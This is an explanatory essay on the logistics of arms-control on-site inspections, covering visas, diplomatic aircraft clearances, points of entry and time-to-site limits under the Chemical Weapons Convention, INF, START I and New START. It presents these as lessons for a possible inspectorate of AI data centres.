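# How inspectors reach a site: points of entry, visas and aircraft clearances in arms control, and what an AI inspectorate could adopt

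## What happens between a demand for inspection and arrival at the site

In arms control, an on-site inspection is a visit by officials from outside a state to check whether that state is keeping a treaty. The body that sends them, the inspectorate, can be an international organisation, such as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, or a state inspecting its treaty partner, as the United States and Russia did with each other's missile bases. The state that receives the visit is the inspected state. Most inspections are routine visits to places the state has declared. A challenge inspection is a short-notice inspection of a site where somebody suspects a violation, whether or not the state declared it.

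Inspectors need visas, permission for their aircraft to cross the border, and transport from the airport to the site. During those hours, the inspected state can truck equipment away, burn papers, erase disks and tell the staff what to say. Delay ruins inspections that depend on something portable, but it matters less when inspectors are looking for a large building or for chemicals that leave lasting traces in soil. Negotiators have therefore settled much of the journey in the treaties themselves, before anyone demands an inspection, and a body that inspected AI data centres would need to do the same.

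### The steps in order

The time to site is the number of hours from the demand for an inspection to the team's arrival at the site. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the worldwide ban on chemical weapons, has rules for nearly every step in between. The *Annex on Implementation and Verification* (the Verification Annex), on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, contains these rules.

A government needs only the agreement of its own officials to inspect a treaty partner, while an international organisation may first have to consider a member's demand. After the decision to inspect, the inspectorate chooses its team and transport, because it must include these details when it notifies the inspected state. Under the annex, the notification covers the type of inspection, the site, the inspectors' names, the time and means of arrival, the clearance for any special flight, and the point of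 entry. The point of entry is an airport or other place that the inspected state has named in advance and through which inspectors must enter.

Before flying, the inspectors gather, pack their instruments, and obtain any visas they lack and permission for the aircraft to enter foreign airspace. At the point of entry, border officials check the travellers' identities, and the inspected state may examine the equipment in the team's presence. The annex allows the state to check only whether each item matches its approved description and carries the inspectorate's authenticating documents. The state may turn back an item that fails, but the examination does not extend the deadlines for the journey.

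The inspected state normally provides transport for the last leg, from the point of entry to the site, because the inspectors have no vehicles of their own there and travel with an escort. The time to site ends when the team arrives, though it may still have to attend a briefing by the facility's staff before it can start work.

### Adding up the hours

Some of these steps must happen in order. A consulate cannot issue a visa until the inspectorate has chosen the inspector, and nobody can examine the equipment until the aircraft lands. But packing, visa processing and flight permission can proceed at the same time, in which case only the slowest affects the departure time.

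Advance notice needs separate treatment. It is the minimum time between telling the inspected state that a team is coming and the team's arrival at the point of entry. It runs alongside both the preparation and the flight, so it costs nothing unless it is longer than the two together. The sum is therefore:

**T = D + max(N, max(A, V, P) + F) + C + R**

Here T is the time to site; D is the time to make the decision, choose the team and send the notification; N is the advance notice; A is the time to gather people and equipment; V is the time to get visas; P is the time to get permission to fly; F is the flight time; C is the time for checks at the point of entry; and R is the time for the in-country transfer. If the route crosses several countries, P is the time the slowest country takes to answer.

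An hour saved on F, C or R always takes an hour off the total, but an hour saved on A, V or P may not. For example, a point of entry two hours closer to the site shortens the transfer, and therefore the total, by two hours. A faster flight clearance saves no time if the team is still waiting for visas.

### What the ordinary rules allow

Where states have agreed nothing special, V and P swamp everything else.

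A state may refuse a visa or take weeks to grant one. In the Schengen area, the group of European countries with a common short-stay visa, consulates have 15 calendar days to decide, according to *Principles of issuing a visa decision*, guidance from VFS Global, a company that handles visa applications for governments. They may extend that to 45 days to examine an applicant more closely. In justified cases of urgency they must decide "without delay", but that duty has no deadline in hours. The 15-day limit comes from *Article 23 Decision on the application*, part of the EU's Visa Code, which originally allowed up to 60 days in exceptional cases. Elsewhere there may be no limit in days. SLCAA's *Sierra Leone Civil Aviation Regulations Part 9. Facilitation* (2021), from that country's civil aviation authority, calls only for action on visa applications "as quickly as possible after receipt".

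The rules for aircraft go back to the Chicago Convention of 1944, the founding treaty of international civil aviation (*Convention on International Civil Aviation*, United Nations Treaty Series, 1948). Its first article recognises each state's complete sovereignty over the air above its territory. Inspectors who fly with a scheduled airline do not have to wait for permission to enter, because the service already has it, but they must wait for the timetable and can bring only what the airline will carry. They can instead use a non-scheduled aircraft that the inspectorate owns or charters. What such an aircraft may do depends on whether it counts as a state aircraft or a civil one.

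Article 3 treats aircraft used in military, customs and police services as state aircraft, which may not fly over or land in another country without that country's authorisation. This rule covers an air force transport carrying inspectors.

Article 5 gives civil aircraft on non-scheduled flights more freedom. They may fly into another member state's territory, cross it without stopping, or land for purposes such as refuelling, all without prior permission, although the state they are flying over can order them to land. But an inspection flight has to set people down, and when an aircraft carries passengers for hire, the state where they get off may impose such "regulations, conditions or limitations" as it considers desirable. A state could delay a chartered inspection flight for days by applying its usual application period. Article 9 also allows it to close its whole airspace immediately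 in an emergency, provided that it does so for aircraft of every nationality. Article 10 lets it choose the airports at which arriving aircraft must land for customs. Passengers remain subject to its immigration law under Article 13, so a plane can land lawfully even if nobody aboard is allowed to leave the airport.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is the UN agency for civil aviation. Its *Annex 9* (2025) bars states from demanding an application more than three working days ahead for flights that only cross a country or stop there to refuel. It sets no such limit for flights that deliver passengers for hire, and recommends only that each state publish how much time it needs.

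An inspectorate also cannot be sure that a charter will count as civil. In *Application modalities for diplomatic clearances for any foreign state aircraft*, Luxembourg's Directorate of Defence says that state aircraft include those "made available and used only in public interest missions", which fairly describes an inspection flight. Such a charter would need a diplomatic clearance, the permission that governments give to one another's official aircraft.

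Published lead times for these clearances run to days. Global Affairs Canada's *State, military or scientific overflight authorization* asks for applications at least three working days before entry and allows exceptions only in specific circumstances, such as unforeseeable government business flights. An application made on a Friday evening therefore wouldn't normally allow entry until about the following Wednesday evening. Serbia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Overflight*, asks for 72 hours and warns its own officials that other countries most commonly want three to five working days, and some want fifteen. The United States asked for two business days' notice on requests to the State Department, according to a 2012 archived copy of the U.S. Mission to the United Nations' page.

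According to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) document *Section 6. National Security and Interception Procedures*, state aircraft from seven countries, including China and Russia, also need an FAA routing authorisation before the US State Department will issue a diplomatic clearance, so the two waits add together. Chartering a civil aircraft registered in one of these countries would not avoid the need for the authorisation, unless its operator already held FAA approval as a foreign air carrier.

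Clearances also expire. A Serbian clearance is valid from three hours before the stated time to 72 hours after it, unless the applicant requests otherwise. American clearances cover "a specific time and purpose", according to the FAA's *Chapter 5. Special Flight Handling*. An inspectorate that relied on routine clearances would have to apply again for each inspection, and each application would alert the inspected state.

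### Five ways to shorten the journey

Treaties deal with these delays by having the paperwork done before anyone demands an inspection. The Verification Annex contains four of the five usual arrangements.

Designated inspectors are those on a list that the inspected state has already accepted, and the inspectorate picks its team from that list. Under the Verification Annex, a state has 30 days to reject a proposed name in writing, and silence counts as acceptance. It may object to someone later, but once it has received notice of an inspection, it may not try to remove anyone from that team. The list shortens D because the inspectorate can choose a team without negotiating over it. Consulates can also start work on the names before any inspection is expected.

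That makes a standing visa possible. A multiple-entry visa, issued before any demand and valid for repeated visits, reduces V to zero. States already grant such visas without a treaty, and Schengen consulates can make them valid for up to five years. But the European Commission's *Commission implementing decision establishing rules on the issuing of multiple-entry visas* (2025) ended them for Russians living in Russia on 7 November 2025, with exceptions for journalists among others. Those affected must now apply afresh for every trip, as The Moscow Times reported in *EU Bans Russians from Multi-Entry Schengen Visas* (2025). By the following March, Russians were a tenth as likely to receive one, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russians now 10 times less likely to receive multiple-entry Schengen visas* (2026). The measure concerned ordinary travellers, not inspectors, but it shows how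 quickly a government can stop issuing these visas when no treaty obliges it to continue. The annex creates that obligation for designated inspectors.

Named points of entry shorten R, and probably C as well, because the inspected state knows where to keep its escorts and examiners. The time saved depends on where those points are. If the annex only required a state to name a point of entry, the state could choose one airport in a far corner of its territory, so the annex also limits the travelling time from any site to the nearest point of entry.

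A standing diplomatic clearance number shortens P for the aircraft from days to hours. The number is a permission to enter a state's airspace, which the state issues once and the inspectorate quotes in the flight plan of each inspection flight. P does not fall to zero, because the inspected state must still approve the flight plan and the number is valid only for routes the two sides have agreed.

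The fifth arrangement is pre-positioned equipment, which the inspectorate stores in or near the inspected state before any demand. The annex's general rules do not include this arrangement. It shortens A because the team has less to pack, and it also shortens C if the inspected state examined the instruments when they went into storage. It may also let the team travel on an airline that would not have accepted the instruments as cargo.

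The following figures are invented to show how these arrangements work together. The decision takes 6 hours, the flight 10 and the transfer 8. Without advance agreements, packing takes 24 hours, visas 360 (15 days), flight clearance 72 and the airport checks 4. A standing clearance number cuts flight clearance from 72 hours to 6. Stored equipment cuts packing from 24 hours to 8 and the airport checks from 4 hours to 1.

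| What the two sides have agreed | Slowest preparation | Time to site |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Visas, 360 hours | 388 hours |
| Standing clearance number only | Visas, 360 hours | 388 hours |
| Standing visas only | Flight clearance, 72 hours | 100 hours |
| Standing visas and clearance number | Packing, 24 hours | 52 hours |
| Both of these, and stored equipment | Gathering the team, 8 hours | 33 hours |
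| All three, with 24 hours' advance notice | Advance notice sets the arrival time | 39 hours |

The clearance number saves 48 hours, but only once the visas are in place. In the last row, the team could land 18 hours after the notification, but the treaty makes it wait until 24 hours have passed, so further improvements in visas or aircraft would not bring the inspectors to the site any sooner.

### Time to site and site warning time

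An inspectorate needs a short site warning time more than a short time to site. The site warning time is the number of hours from site designation, when the inspectorate tells the state which site the inspectors will visit, to the team's arrival there. It matters because a state that wants to hide something at one site among many needs to know which one will be inspected. The site warning time can be much shorter than the time to site.

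In the 39-hour journey in the last row of the table, the notification goes out at hour 6, and the team lands at hour 30, clears the checks at hour 31 and reaches the site at hour 39. The people at the site have 33 hours to prepare if the notification names it, but only 8 if the team leader waits until the checks are over to name it. The time to site is 39 hours in both cases.

Treaties differ on when the site is named. Under the general rules of the Verification Annex, it is given in the notification, whereas American and Russian inspectors under the New START treaty named it only after they had landed. Even when the site is named late, the inspected state learns from the notification that a team is coming, and if it has only two or three places worth hiding, it can start cleaning all of them. If each airport serves only certain sites, the point of entry may narrow the possibilities further.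 The remaining 8 hours in the example are the transfer within the country. The inspected state supplies the transport, so a late bus or a long detour gives it more warning.

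## American and Russian inspectors, from the INF Treaty to New START

In the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty), the United States and the Soviet Union addressed delays such as late buses and long detours by giving the host a deadline, in hours, for getting inspectors to a site. The treaty banned both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Two more treaties limited their longer-range nuclear weapons: START I, which they signed in 1991, and New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010. Negotiators carried the travel rules over from one treaty to the next and changed those that had caused trouble. Inspectors travelled under the New START rules until the pandemic stopped inspections in March 2020. When the two governments considered resuming inspections in 2022, they disagreed about the airspace and visas of the countries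 inspectors had to pass through.

### The INF Treaty's nine-hour limit

Most of the paperwork came before the first inspection. Within a day of the INF Treaty's entry into force, each side had to hand over its lists of inspectors and aircrew, each with no more than 200 names. The other side had 20 days to reply, and 30 days to issue visas valid for at least 24 months and supply a standing diplomatic clearance number for the inspectors' aircraft.

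The treaty named Washington and San Francisco as the points of entry for inspections on American territory, and Moscow and Irkutsk for those on Soviet territory. Soviet missile bases stretched from the Baltic region to Drovyanaya, east of Lake Baikal, so a single airport would have been very far from some of them. Each team had to use the point of entry closest to its site. A government had to give five months' notice before changing a point of entry.

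The inspecting side did not reveal which site it had chosen until its team had landed. At least 16 hours before landing, it sent a notification through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, the offices through which the two governments exchange arms control messages. The notification gave the airport, the arrival time, the names of the team and crew, and the time at which the team leader would name the site. That time had to be between 4 and 24 hours after the expected landing, or up to 48 hours after it in the first round of inspections, when each side was checking the other's initial declarations.

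The inspecting side filed a flight plan at least six hours before take-off from the last airfield outside the host's airspace, quoting the clearance number and asking for priority. The host had to approve the plan at least three hours before take-off. If the inspecting side filed the plan with the notification, 16 hours' notice was enough for a flight of up to ten hours from that airfield.

The host had nine hours to get the team to the site, starting at the time the notification gave for naming it, whether or not the team was ready to leave. This discouraged delay at the airport. The host had to finish examining the team's equipment, such as radiation detectors, before the team set off, and any examination that continued after the start time used up part of the nine hours. A team leader could name the site early, but the nine hours would still run from the original time, so this would only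 give the site more warning.

Within one hour of the time for naming the site, the host also had to stop missiles, launchers and their support equipment from leaving it. A host that meant to cheat might ignore this restriction, but American satellites could then see a missile being driven out of the base at a time when any such movement broke the treaty.

The inspecting side had a mild remedy if a delay kept its team from arriving within the nine hours. It could go ahead anyway or cancel, and a cancelled inspection did not count against its quota. But if it cancelled, it lost the element of surprise, because the host now knew which site had interested it.

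With the minimum notice, a team reached its site between 29 and 49 hours after the notification. The team landed after 16 hours, named the site 4 to 24 hours later, and took another 9 hours to get there by road or domestic aircraft, so the site always had 9 hours' warning.

### What START I kept and what it changed

START I covered many more kinds of weapon and inspection than the INF Treaty, but its *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* kept the 16 hours' notice, the rule that inspectors name the site after landing, and the nine-hour limit. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* explains the reasons for many of the details, some of which go back to awkward moments in INF inspections.

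Soviet officials had billed the United States for parking and guarding its inspection aircraft, while the Americans had not charged for the same services. START I made the host country pay for them. The two sides also had to arrange for Soviet diplomats to meet inspection aircraft at Travis Air Force Base, which served as the San Francisco point of entry. The base lay outside the area in which diplomats from the San Francisco consulate could travel freely, so the two sides agreed that the embassy or consulate would telephone the State Department at least four hours before a landing with the diplomats' names and their car's registration number.

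Each side could now list up to 400 inspectors. The negotiators wanted a pool large enough to fill the teams but small enough to check, and the FBI did the checking for the United States. To limit the FBI's workload, the negotiators allowed each government to change its list only once every 21 days and to add at most 30 inspectors each time.

A host could refuse an inspector only if that person was under indictment in its territory, had a criminal conviction, or had once been expelled by the host. It could refuse monitors, who kept a permanent watch on what left certain missile factories, for any reason. Monitors were a greater counter-intelligence concern because they spent more time in the country and had more freedom to move around it.

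The aircraft clearance number was valid for one calendar year, and the host had to supply the next year's number at least 30 days before that year began. Because renewal followed a fixed schedule, the host could not infer from it that an inspection was coming.

START I let each of the two main parties choose two or three points of entry and change them without the other's consent. But according to the American commentary, the nine-hour limit obliged each side to choose airports well placed for its own sites.

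Bases for road-mobile missiles were an exception. When a team chose one of these bases to check its declared numbers, launchers out on the road had 24 hours to return. The host also had 24 hours to deliver the inspectors, because they could not finish their count until the launchers were back.

A team already in the country could go on to a second site served by the same airport. If it returned to the airport first, the host again had nine hours from the time for naming the new site. If it went straight there, the host had 18 hours, because the two sites might lie far apart and the aircrew needed rest. Neither route required a new international flight or another 16 hours' notice. Having inspectors already in the country therefore removes much of the time needed to reach a site, though the second site had at least as much warning as the first.

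The negotiators also expected travel to become harder in a crisis. If either government dispersed its nuclear forces from their bases in an emergency, which the treaty called an operational dispersal, inspections could stop. Flights carrying monitors and their cargo could continue, but the two governments would have to agree on each one through diplomatic channels instead of relying on the standing arrangements.

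### New START, step by step

START I expired on 5 December 2009. New START entered into force on 5 February 2011 and limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers and 1,550 deployed warheads. Its inspectors could visit declared facilities and some formerly declared ones. It had no challenge inspections, so a government could take its time choosing the day of each inspection. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, written for the Senate, is the main account of how the travel rules were supposed to work.

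The first inspections could take place 60 days after entry into force. The two governments exchanged lists of up to 300 inspectors each within 25 days. They then had 30 days to issue visas, which left five days before inspections could begin. Later changes could add up to 30 inspectors at a time, but no more than once every 45 days.

Under New START, a host could object to an inspector on the same narrow grounds as under START I, or because it had previously had that person removed from the inspector list for breaking the inspection rules. It could object to any aircrew member it found unacceptable. A government could not have used this power to keep a team from travelling, because the treaty also let inspectors take scheduled airline flights.

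The *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty* contained the rules for aircraft. Within five days of entry into force, each side listed the types of aircraft it meant to use, and a type counted as agreed unless the other side objected within ten days. Each side then issued standing diplomatic clearance numbers for the other's aircraft, an arrangement also found in the Chemical Weapons Convention. Inspection flights used the call sign "START-XXX", with numbers in the odd hundreds for American aircraft and the even hundreds for Russian ones, so that a controller could tell at once whose aircraft it was and why it was there.

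Each side had two airports as points of entry, and a shared database recorded which sites were assigned to each airport. A government could change an airport with three months' notice, compared with five months under the earlier treaties.

With these arrangements in place, an inspection could follow a timetable like the one below. The times are invented and all use one clock.

Suppose the United States notifies Russia at 9 a.m. on a Monday that it is sending an inspection team. It must send the notification during normal working hours and at least 32 hours before the team lands, so the team can land no earlier than 5 p.m. on Tuesday. If the aircraft is due to leave a German airfield at 2 p.m. on Tuesday, Russia must approve the flight plan by 11 a.m. that day.

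Russian escorts and American embassy staff meet the team at the airport. The escorts may examine any equipment the team has brought. Models on the agreed list are presumed harmless, but the escorts may still object that a particular item has been modified.

The team leader has until 9 p.m., four hours after landing, to hand over a written note naming the site and the type of inspection. If the site is a missile, submarine or bomber base, an escort then has to tell the leader how many of its deployed weapons are present. The number may be fewer than half of the base's land-based missiles, fewer than 30 per cent of its submarine-launched missiles, or fewer than 70 per cent of its bombers. If so, the leader can choose another site assigned to the same airport, or the team can go home without using up an inspection.

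Russia must then deliver the team to the site by 9 p.m. on Wednesday, 24 hours after the time for naming it. The escorts choose the route and the vehicle.

### Sixty hours to the site, 24 hours of warning

In the Monday example, the team arrives 32 + 4 + 24 = 60 hours after notification, assuming the minimum notice and the full time allowed under both later limits. The rule on working hours could add more, though this hardly mattered for inspections planned weeks ahead. A government that decided on an inspection at 7 p.m. on a Friday and sent the notification at 9 a.m. on Monday might not have its team at the site until 122 hours after the decision.

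The table compares the three treaties for ordinary short-notice inspections. It omits the 48-hour window for naming a site in the first round and START I's exception for road-mobile missiles.

| | INF Treaty | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most inspectors on a list | 200 | 400 | 300 |
| Minimum notice before landing | 16 hours | 16 hours | 32 hours |
| Time for naming the site, after landing | 4 to 24 hours | 4 to 24 hours | Within 4 hours |
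| Limit on the transfer | 9 hours | 9 hours | 24 hours |
| Notification to arrival, at minimum notice | 29 to 49 hours | 29 to 49 hours | Up to 60 hours |
| Site warning, if the host uses the full limit | 9 hours | 9 hours | 24 hours |

New START doubled the notice and gave the host more than twice as long to transfer inspectors to the site. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* says the negotiators allowed more time so that hosts could move inspectors safely and fewer teams would miss the deadline because of weather or transport problems. Hosts had evidently missed the earlier nine-hour limit through no fault of their own. A snowstorm could delay a team and lead to an argument about whether to cancel the inspection.

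The extra 15 hours gave a host acting in bad faith more time to prepare the site. The 24-hour limit also put less pressure on hosts to choose convenient airports.

Several other rules made the slower journey tolerable. Every missile and heavy bomber carried a unique identifier, which the host had to record in the shared database. As under the INF Treaty, the host also had to restrict movements at a site before the inspectors arrived. Under the *Annex on Inspection Activities to the Protocol to the Treaty*, the inspectors could read the identifiers of non-deployed missiles that were at the site when those restrictions began. A slower journey therefore did not give the host a later, more convenient date for the count. Missiles are also large, and satellites can watch the roads and railways around a base.

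The host's general warning, the time between learning that a team was coming and learning which site it would inspect, changed less. Under START I it was between 20 and 40 hours at the minimum notice. Under New START it was between 32 and 36 hours, depending on how quickly the team leader named the site. The earlier treaties had let the leader wait at the airport for up to a day before naming a site, while staff at every site the airport served waited to find out. New START removed that option. Under either treaty, staff at a base in western Russia had less reason to expect an inspection once they learned that a team was landing in the east.

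A second inspection was again much quicker. Within the same four hours at the airport, the team leader had to announce that the team intended to go on to another site, but did not have to name that site until near the end of the first inspection. The host then had 24 hours to get the team there, compared with the 60 hours for the first site.

### Gateways and locked containers

American teams normally set out from forward bases called gateways rather than from Washington. Inspectors assembled and prepared there before the last flight, using Darmstadt in Germany for western Russia and Yokota Air Base in Japan for the east. Darmstadt is just south of Frankfurt, and Moscow is about three hours by air from the Frankfurt area.

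A gateway shortened both the preparation and the flight, but under New START this didn't bring the team to the site any sooner, because the 32 hours' notice was longer than preparation and flight combined. The gateway did leave more time for delays. With only three hours left to fly, a team could lose half a day to a faulty engine or a missing inspector and still land on time. It also began work more rested than a team that had just flown from America.

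The practice of storing inspection equipment at points of entry dates back to the INF Treaty. The inspecting side kept its equipment in tamper-proof containers inside a secure building, under what the treaty called a "dual key" system, so neither side could get in without the other. START I gave each side a right to store equipment at the other's airports, in containers with its own locks and seals. Under New START the host could provide the containers, but the locks and seals still belonged to the inspecting side, and representatives of both sides had to be present when anyone opened a container.

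Intact seals gave the inspectors evidence that nobody had tampered with their instruments between visits. The arrangement also addressed the host's concern that inspectors might add something to the store unobserved. The host did not examine stored instruments again, because its right to examine equipment applied when the equipment entered the country. Storing the instruments also let the team travel on an ordinary airliner, an option that became more relevant in 2022.

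### The dispute over airspace and visas

The two governments stopped inspections in March 2020 because of COVID-19. In early 2021 they extended the treaty by five years, the maximum it allowed, but inspections had not restarted when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. European states and Canada closed their airspace to Russian aircraft within days, and the United States soon did the same.

In August 2022 Russia withdrew all its sites from inspection. Its Foreign Ministry argued that American inspectors could still reach Russia but Russian inspectors could no longer reach the United States. Allies of the United States had closed their airspace to Russian aircraft, normal flights between the two countries had stopped, and inspectors and crews could not rely on getting visas for the countries where they had to stop on the way. In Moscow's view, resuming inspections under those conditions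 would have given the United States a one-sided advantage. The State Department replied that American sanctions were compatible with the treaty and did not prevent Russian inspections in the United States.

Both statements could be true. The United States was describing its own rules, and it could issue visas and honour the standing clearance numbers while routes across Europe stayed closed. Under the Chicago Convention, each state is sovereign over its own airspace, so an American clearance number is valid only in American airspace. A Russian government aircraft bound for Washington would also need permission from every state on its path. An American visa likewise does not entitle a Russian pilot to stay overnight in Germany.

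Russian inspectors still had two possible ways to travel, however. New START allowed them to take scheduled flights to any point of entry with airline service. Direct flights from Russia had ended, but inspectors could connect through countries such as Turkey, which had kept its airspace open. An aircraft could also have flown from the Russian Far East to San Francisco over the open ocean, where no state can close the airspace. That flight would have been long and given access only to the sites assigned to the San Francisco airport, and the two sides might have had to change the agreed route, which takes 30 days' notice. New START also let inspectors travel on aircraft making observation flights under the Open Skies Treaty, but this was no longer possible because the United States had left that treaty in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

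Moscow therefore had a real complaint about aircraft and a weaker one about people. A Russian team could probably have reached Washington on commercial flights, but with less control over its timing and luggage. It would also have had much less reason to trust the route, since any transit country could have withdrawn its permission while the inspectors were in the air.

It is harder to see how any of this justified keeping American inspectors out of Russia, since the obstacles were on the way to the United States and Russia could still open its own airspace to an American inspection aircraft. Russia argued from reciprocity, and its legal basis was a clause that let a side temporarily exempt facilities from inspection in exceptional circumstances. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, the two sides had agreed that such exemptions should be infrequent,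 and had included the clause for emergencies unrelated to the strategic relationship between them. Its examples are an air base supporting a military operation and a facility damaged by a natural disaster. This is an American account of the negotiations, but it predates the dispute by more than a decade. Russia applied the clause to every site at once, because of a quarrel with the United States and its allies.

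The *New START Fact Sheet* (2024) from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American group that supports arms control, calls the US provocations that President Vladimir Putin cited when he suspended the treaty in 2023 "imagined". It adds that the suspension only confirmed existing Russian policy. If so, solving the airspace problem might not have brought the inspectors back, but it would have removed a partly correct argument for refusing inspections.

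Many of the missiles covered by the INF Treaty stood in third countries. According to *Implementing the INF-Treaty*, inspections there required those countries' consent, even though only the United States and the Soviet Union were parties to the treaty. Belgium, West Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom accepted inspections on their territory in a separate agreement with the United States. The treaty could then require visas and aircraft clearance numbers for these countries as well.

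New START's sites were all in the United States or Russia, so the treaty did not need host countries. The states between the two were not parties to it and had no obligations to the inspectors. A few of those states could have agreed to let through any aircraft with a START call sign and to give transit visas to anyone on the inspectors' lists. Such an agreement would have met most of Russia's stated objections, and it would have been far easier to obtain in 2010 than in 2022.

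### Suspension and expiry

In January 2023 the United States formally found Russia in breach of New START. A State Department spokesperson, quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, said Russia's "refusal to facilitate inspection activities" deprived the United States of important rights. In late February, Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in the treaty.

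In June 2023 the State Department announced that it was revoking the visas of Russian inspectors and aircrew, refusing their pending applications, and revoking the standing clearance numbers for Russian inspection aircraft. It presented these steps as lawful countermeasures to Russia's breach. The single announcement cancelled documents that had taken the United States weeks to vet and issue. The American reply of the previous August no longer held, because Russian inspectors now lacked permission to enter the United States as well as a convenient way to get there.

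Neither side restored the arrangements before New START expired on 5 February 2026. The expiry ended the duty to accept inspectors' names, issue their visas and clear their aircraft. No New START inspection had taken place since March 2020, so the lists and call signs went unused for almost six of the treaty's fifteen years.

In an earlier gap, the two countries went 16 months without a right to inspect each other's strategic forces, from the end of START I in December 2009 until April 2011, when New START first allowed inspections. They still had trained inspectors with recent experience then, and they were negotiating or ratifying the next treaty for most of that time. A successor to New START that copied its timetable would allow up to 55 days for lists and visas before the first team could leave, and the transit states would still have to agree to let the team's aircraft through.

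## Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members, so most of the countries on an inspector's route have duties towards that inspector. New START bound only two governments, and the other countries its inspectors crossed had no duties to them under the treaty. The convention also lets any member demand a challenge inspection of any place under another member's control, which New START did not. No member is publicly known to have demanded one since the convention entered into force in 1997.

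The rules for getting inspectors to a site are in three texts on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site. Part II of the Verification Annex, *General Rules of Verification*, lists what each state must have ready before any inspection. Article IX of the convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, governs how a state requests a challenge inspection, and Part X of the annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, sets most of the time limits. The Technical Secretariat, the OPCW's staff in The Hague, sends the inspectors on the orders of its Director-General.

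### What each state must have ready

A state has 30 days from when it acknowledges the list of proposed inspectors to reject any of them, so a government that is slow to acknowledge the list delays both the acceptances and the visas. A later objection takes effect only after another 30 days, so a government that fears an inspection next week cannot use one to remove inspectors from the team.

Many states have turned down individual inspectors, according to the OPCW's *Background Paper on the Conduct of Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2003). Some refused nationals of particular countries, and others refused their own citizens because they could not grant them immunity at home. Two states rejected so many names that the Secretariat warned them of operational problems, and both then corrected the situation. If they had not, the Director-General could have taken the matter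 to the Executive Council, the OPCW's governing body.

Only inspectors specially designated for challenge inspections may conduct them, and none may be a national of the accusing or the accused state.

Every member state must issue the inspectors entry and transit visas within 30 days of acknowledging the list, and the visas must be valid for at least two years. Such a rule would have addressed the part of Russia's 2022 complaint that concerned transit visas. Members must also respect the team's papers, samples and approved equipment when the team passes through their territory.

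The annex requires each state to supply a standing diplomatic clearance number for inspection aircraft within 30 days of joining, but the number covers only flights into and out of the state that contains the site. Part II does not require a similar clearance from the states the aircraft flies over. A civil charter can usually cross them without prior permission under the Chicago Convention, but a military transport has no such right.

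States must also name their points of entry within 30 days of joining, and a team must be able to reach any site from at least one of them within 12 hours. In 2006 the American point of entry was Washington Dulles airport, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), a bulletin for American companies. The flight from Washington to Hawaii takes roughly eleven hours, which would leave about an hour for everything else. A change of airport takes effect 30 days after the state announces it, so a state cannot use one to obstruct an inspection already under way. If a state names too few airports, the Secretariat can only consult it about adding more.

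The flight plan has the same two deadlines as under the INF Treaty. The Secretariat files it at least six hours before the aircraft leaves the last foreign airfield, and the inspected state approves it at least three hours before that departure. The plan follows the normal international format for civil flights, with the clearance number in the remarks section. Because both deadlines count back from the last departure, inspectors can travel from The Hague to that airfield while they wait for approval.

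The six-hour rule limits how far away that last airfield can be. The minimum notice for a challenge inspection is 12 hours before landing. If the Secretariat files the flight plan with the notification, the aircraft can leave six hours later, and a final flight of up to six hours will not delay the landing. Each further hour of flight delays it by an hour. The INF Treaty's 16 hours' notice allowed a final flight of ten hours, so the OPCW has a greater need for a staging airfield near the border. Filing the plan before the notification would not help, because it would alert the state.

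The inspected state must provide parking, guarding, servicing and fuel for the aircraft. It may not charge landing fees or departure tax, but the Secretariat pays for the fuel, guarding and servicing. Under START I, the host paid for parking and guarding. Both rules take away an excuse that an unwilling host could use to turn an aircraft away or leave it stranded.

Two smaller rules leave the inspected state with fewer excuses. It must acknowledge a notification within one hour, so the Secretariat soon knows if a message has not arrived. The convention's members also approve the list of inspection equipment in advance, so officials at the airport cannot dispute whether an instrument is allowed at all.

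### From the request to the landing

The accusing state sends its request to the Director-General and the Executive Council at the same time. The request names the state to be inspected and the point of entry, describes the size and type of the site, and sets out the evidence. The accusing state may give the site's location later, as long as the Director-General can pass it on at least 12 hours before the team lands. The Director-General acknowledges the request within an hour and immediately checks that it is complete, and preparations then begin.

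The Council can stop the inspection if it finds the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. It must decide within 12 hours of receiving the request, by a three-quarters majority of all its members, not just those voting. The convention gives the Council 41 members, so stopping an inspection takes 31 votes. The state that requested the inspection and the state to be inspected may not take part in the decision. If both sit on the Council, 39 members remain, and the inspection goes ahead if nine of them abstain or are absent.

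Under Article IX, the Council's deliberations may not delay the inspection, so the Director-General can notify the inspected state while the Council is still considering the request. The American bulletin instead places the notification after the Council has declined to intervene, which would put the earliest landing 24 hours after the request instead of 12. Waiting would gain little, because the team cannot land before the Council's 12 hours are over even if the notification goes out as soon as the request arrives. At worst, notifying the state without waiting would result in a wasted flight.

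Sending the request to the Council can alert the accused state. If that state is a member, it learns at once that someone has accused it and what type of site is in question. If it is not a member, one of the Council's 41 governments may tell it. The accuser can keep it from knowing which site is in question by withholding the location while the inspectors travel towards the region, but this helps only if the accused state has several sites that fit the description.

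### From the landing to the site

In a routine inspection, the host must help the team reach the site within 12 hours of landing. In a challenge inspection, Part X allows 24 hours for a declared site and 36 hours for any other, even though delay does the most harm in these inspections.

The extra time is for negotiating the site's perimeter, the line around the area that the inspectors may examine. At an undeclared site, the host has 24 hours after the team lands to accept the accuser's perimeter or propose another, and then up to 12 more to finish taking the team to the site. The host may set off with the team from hour 12 without waiting for agreement. If the two sides still disagree when they reach the site, they can negotiate there for another 72 hours. The host must therefore let the team inside within 108 hours of landing (36 plus 72).

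The American bulletin's table of maximum times is stricter than Part X in one case. It allows 24 hours to reach an undeclared site if the United States accepts the requested perimeter, whereas the wording of Part X allows 36.

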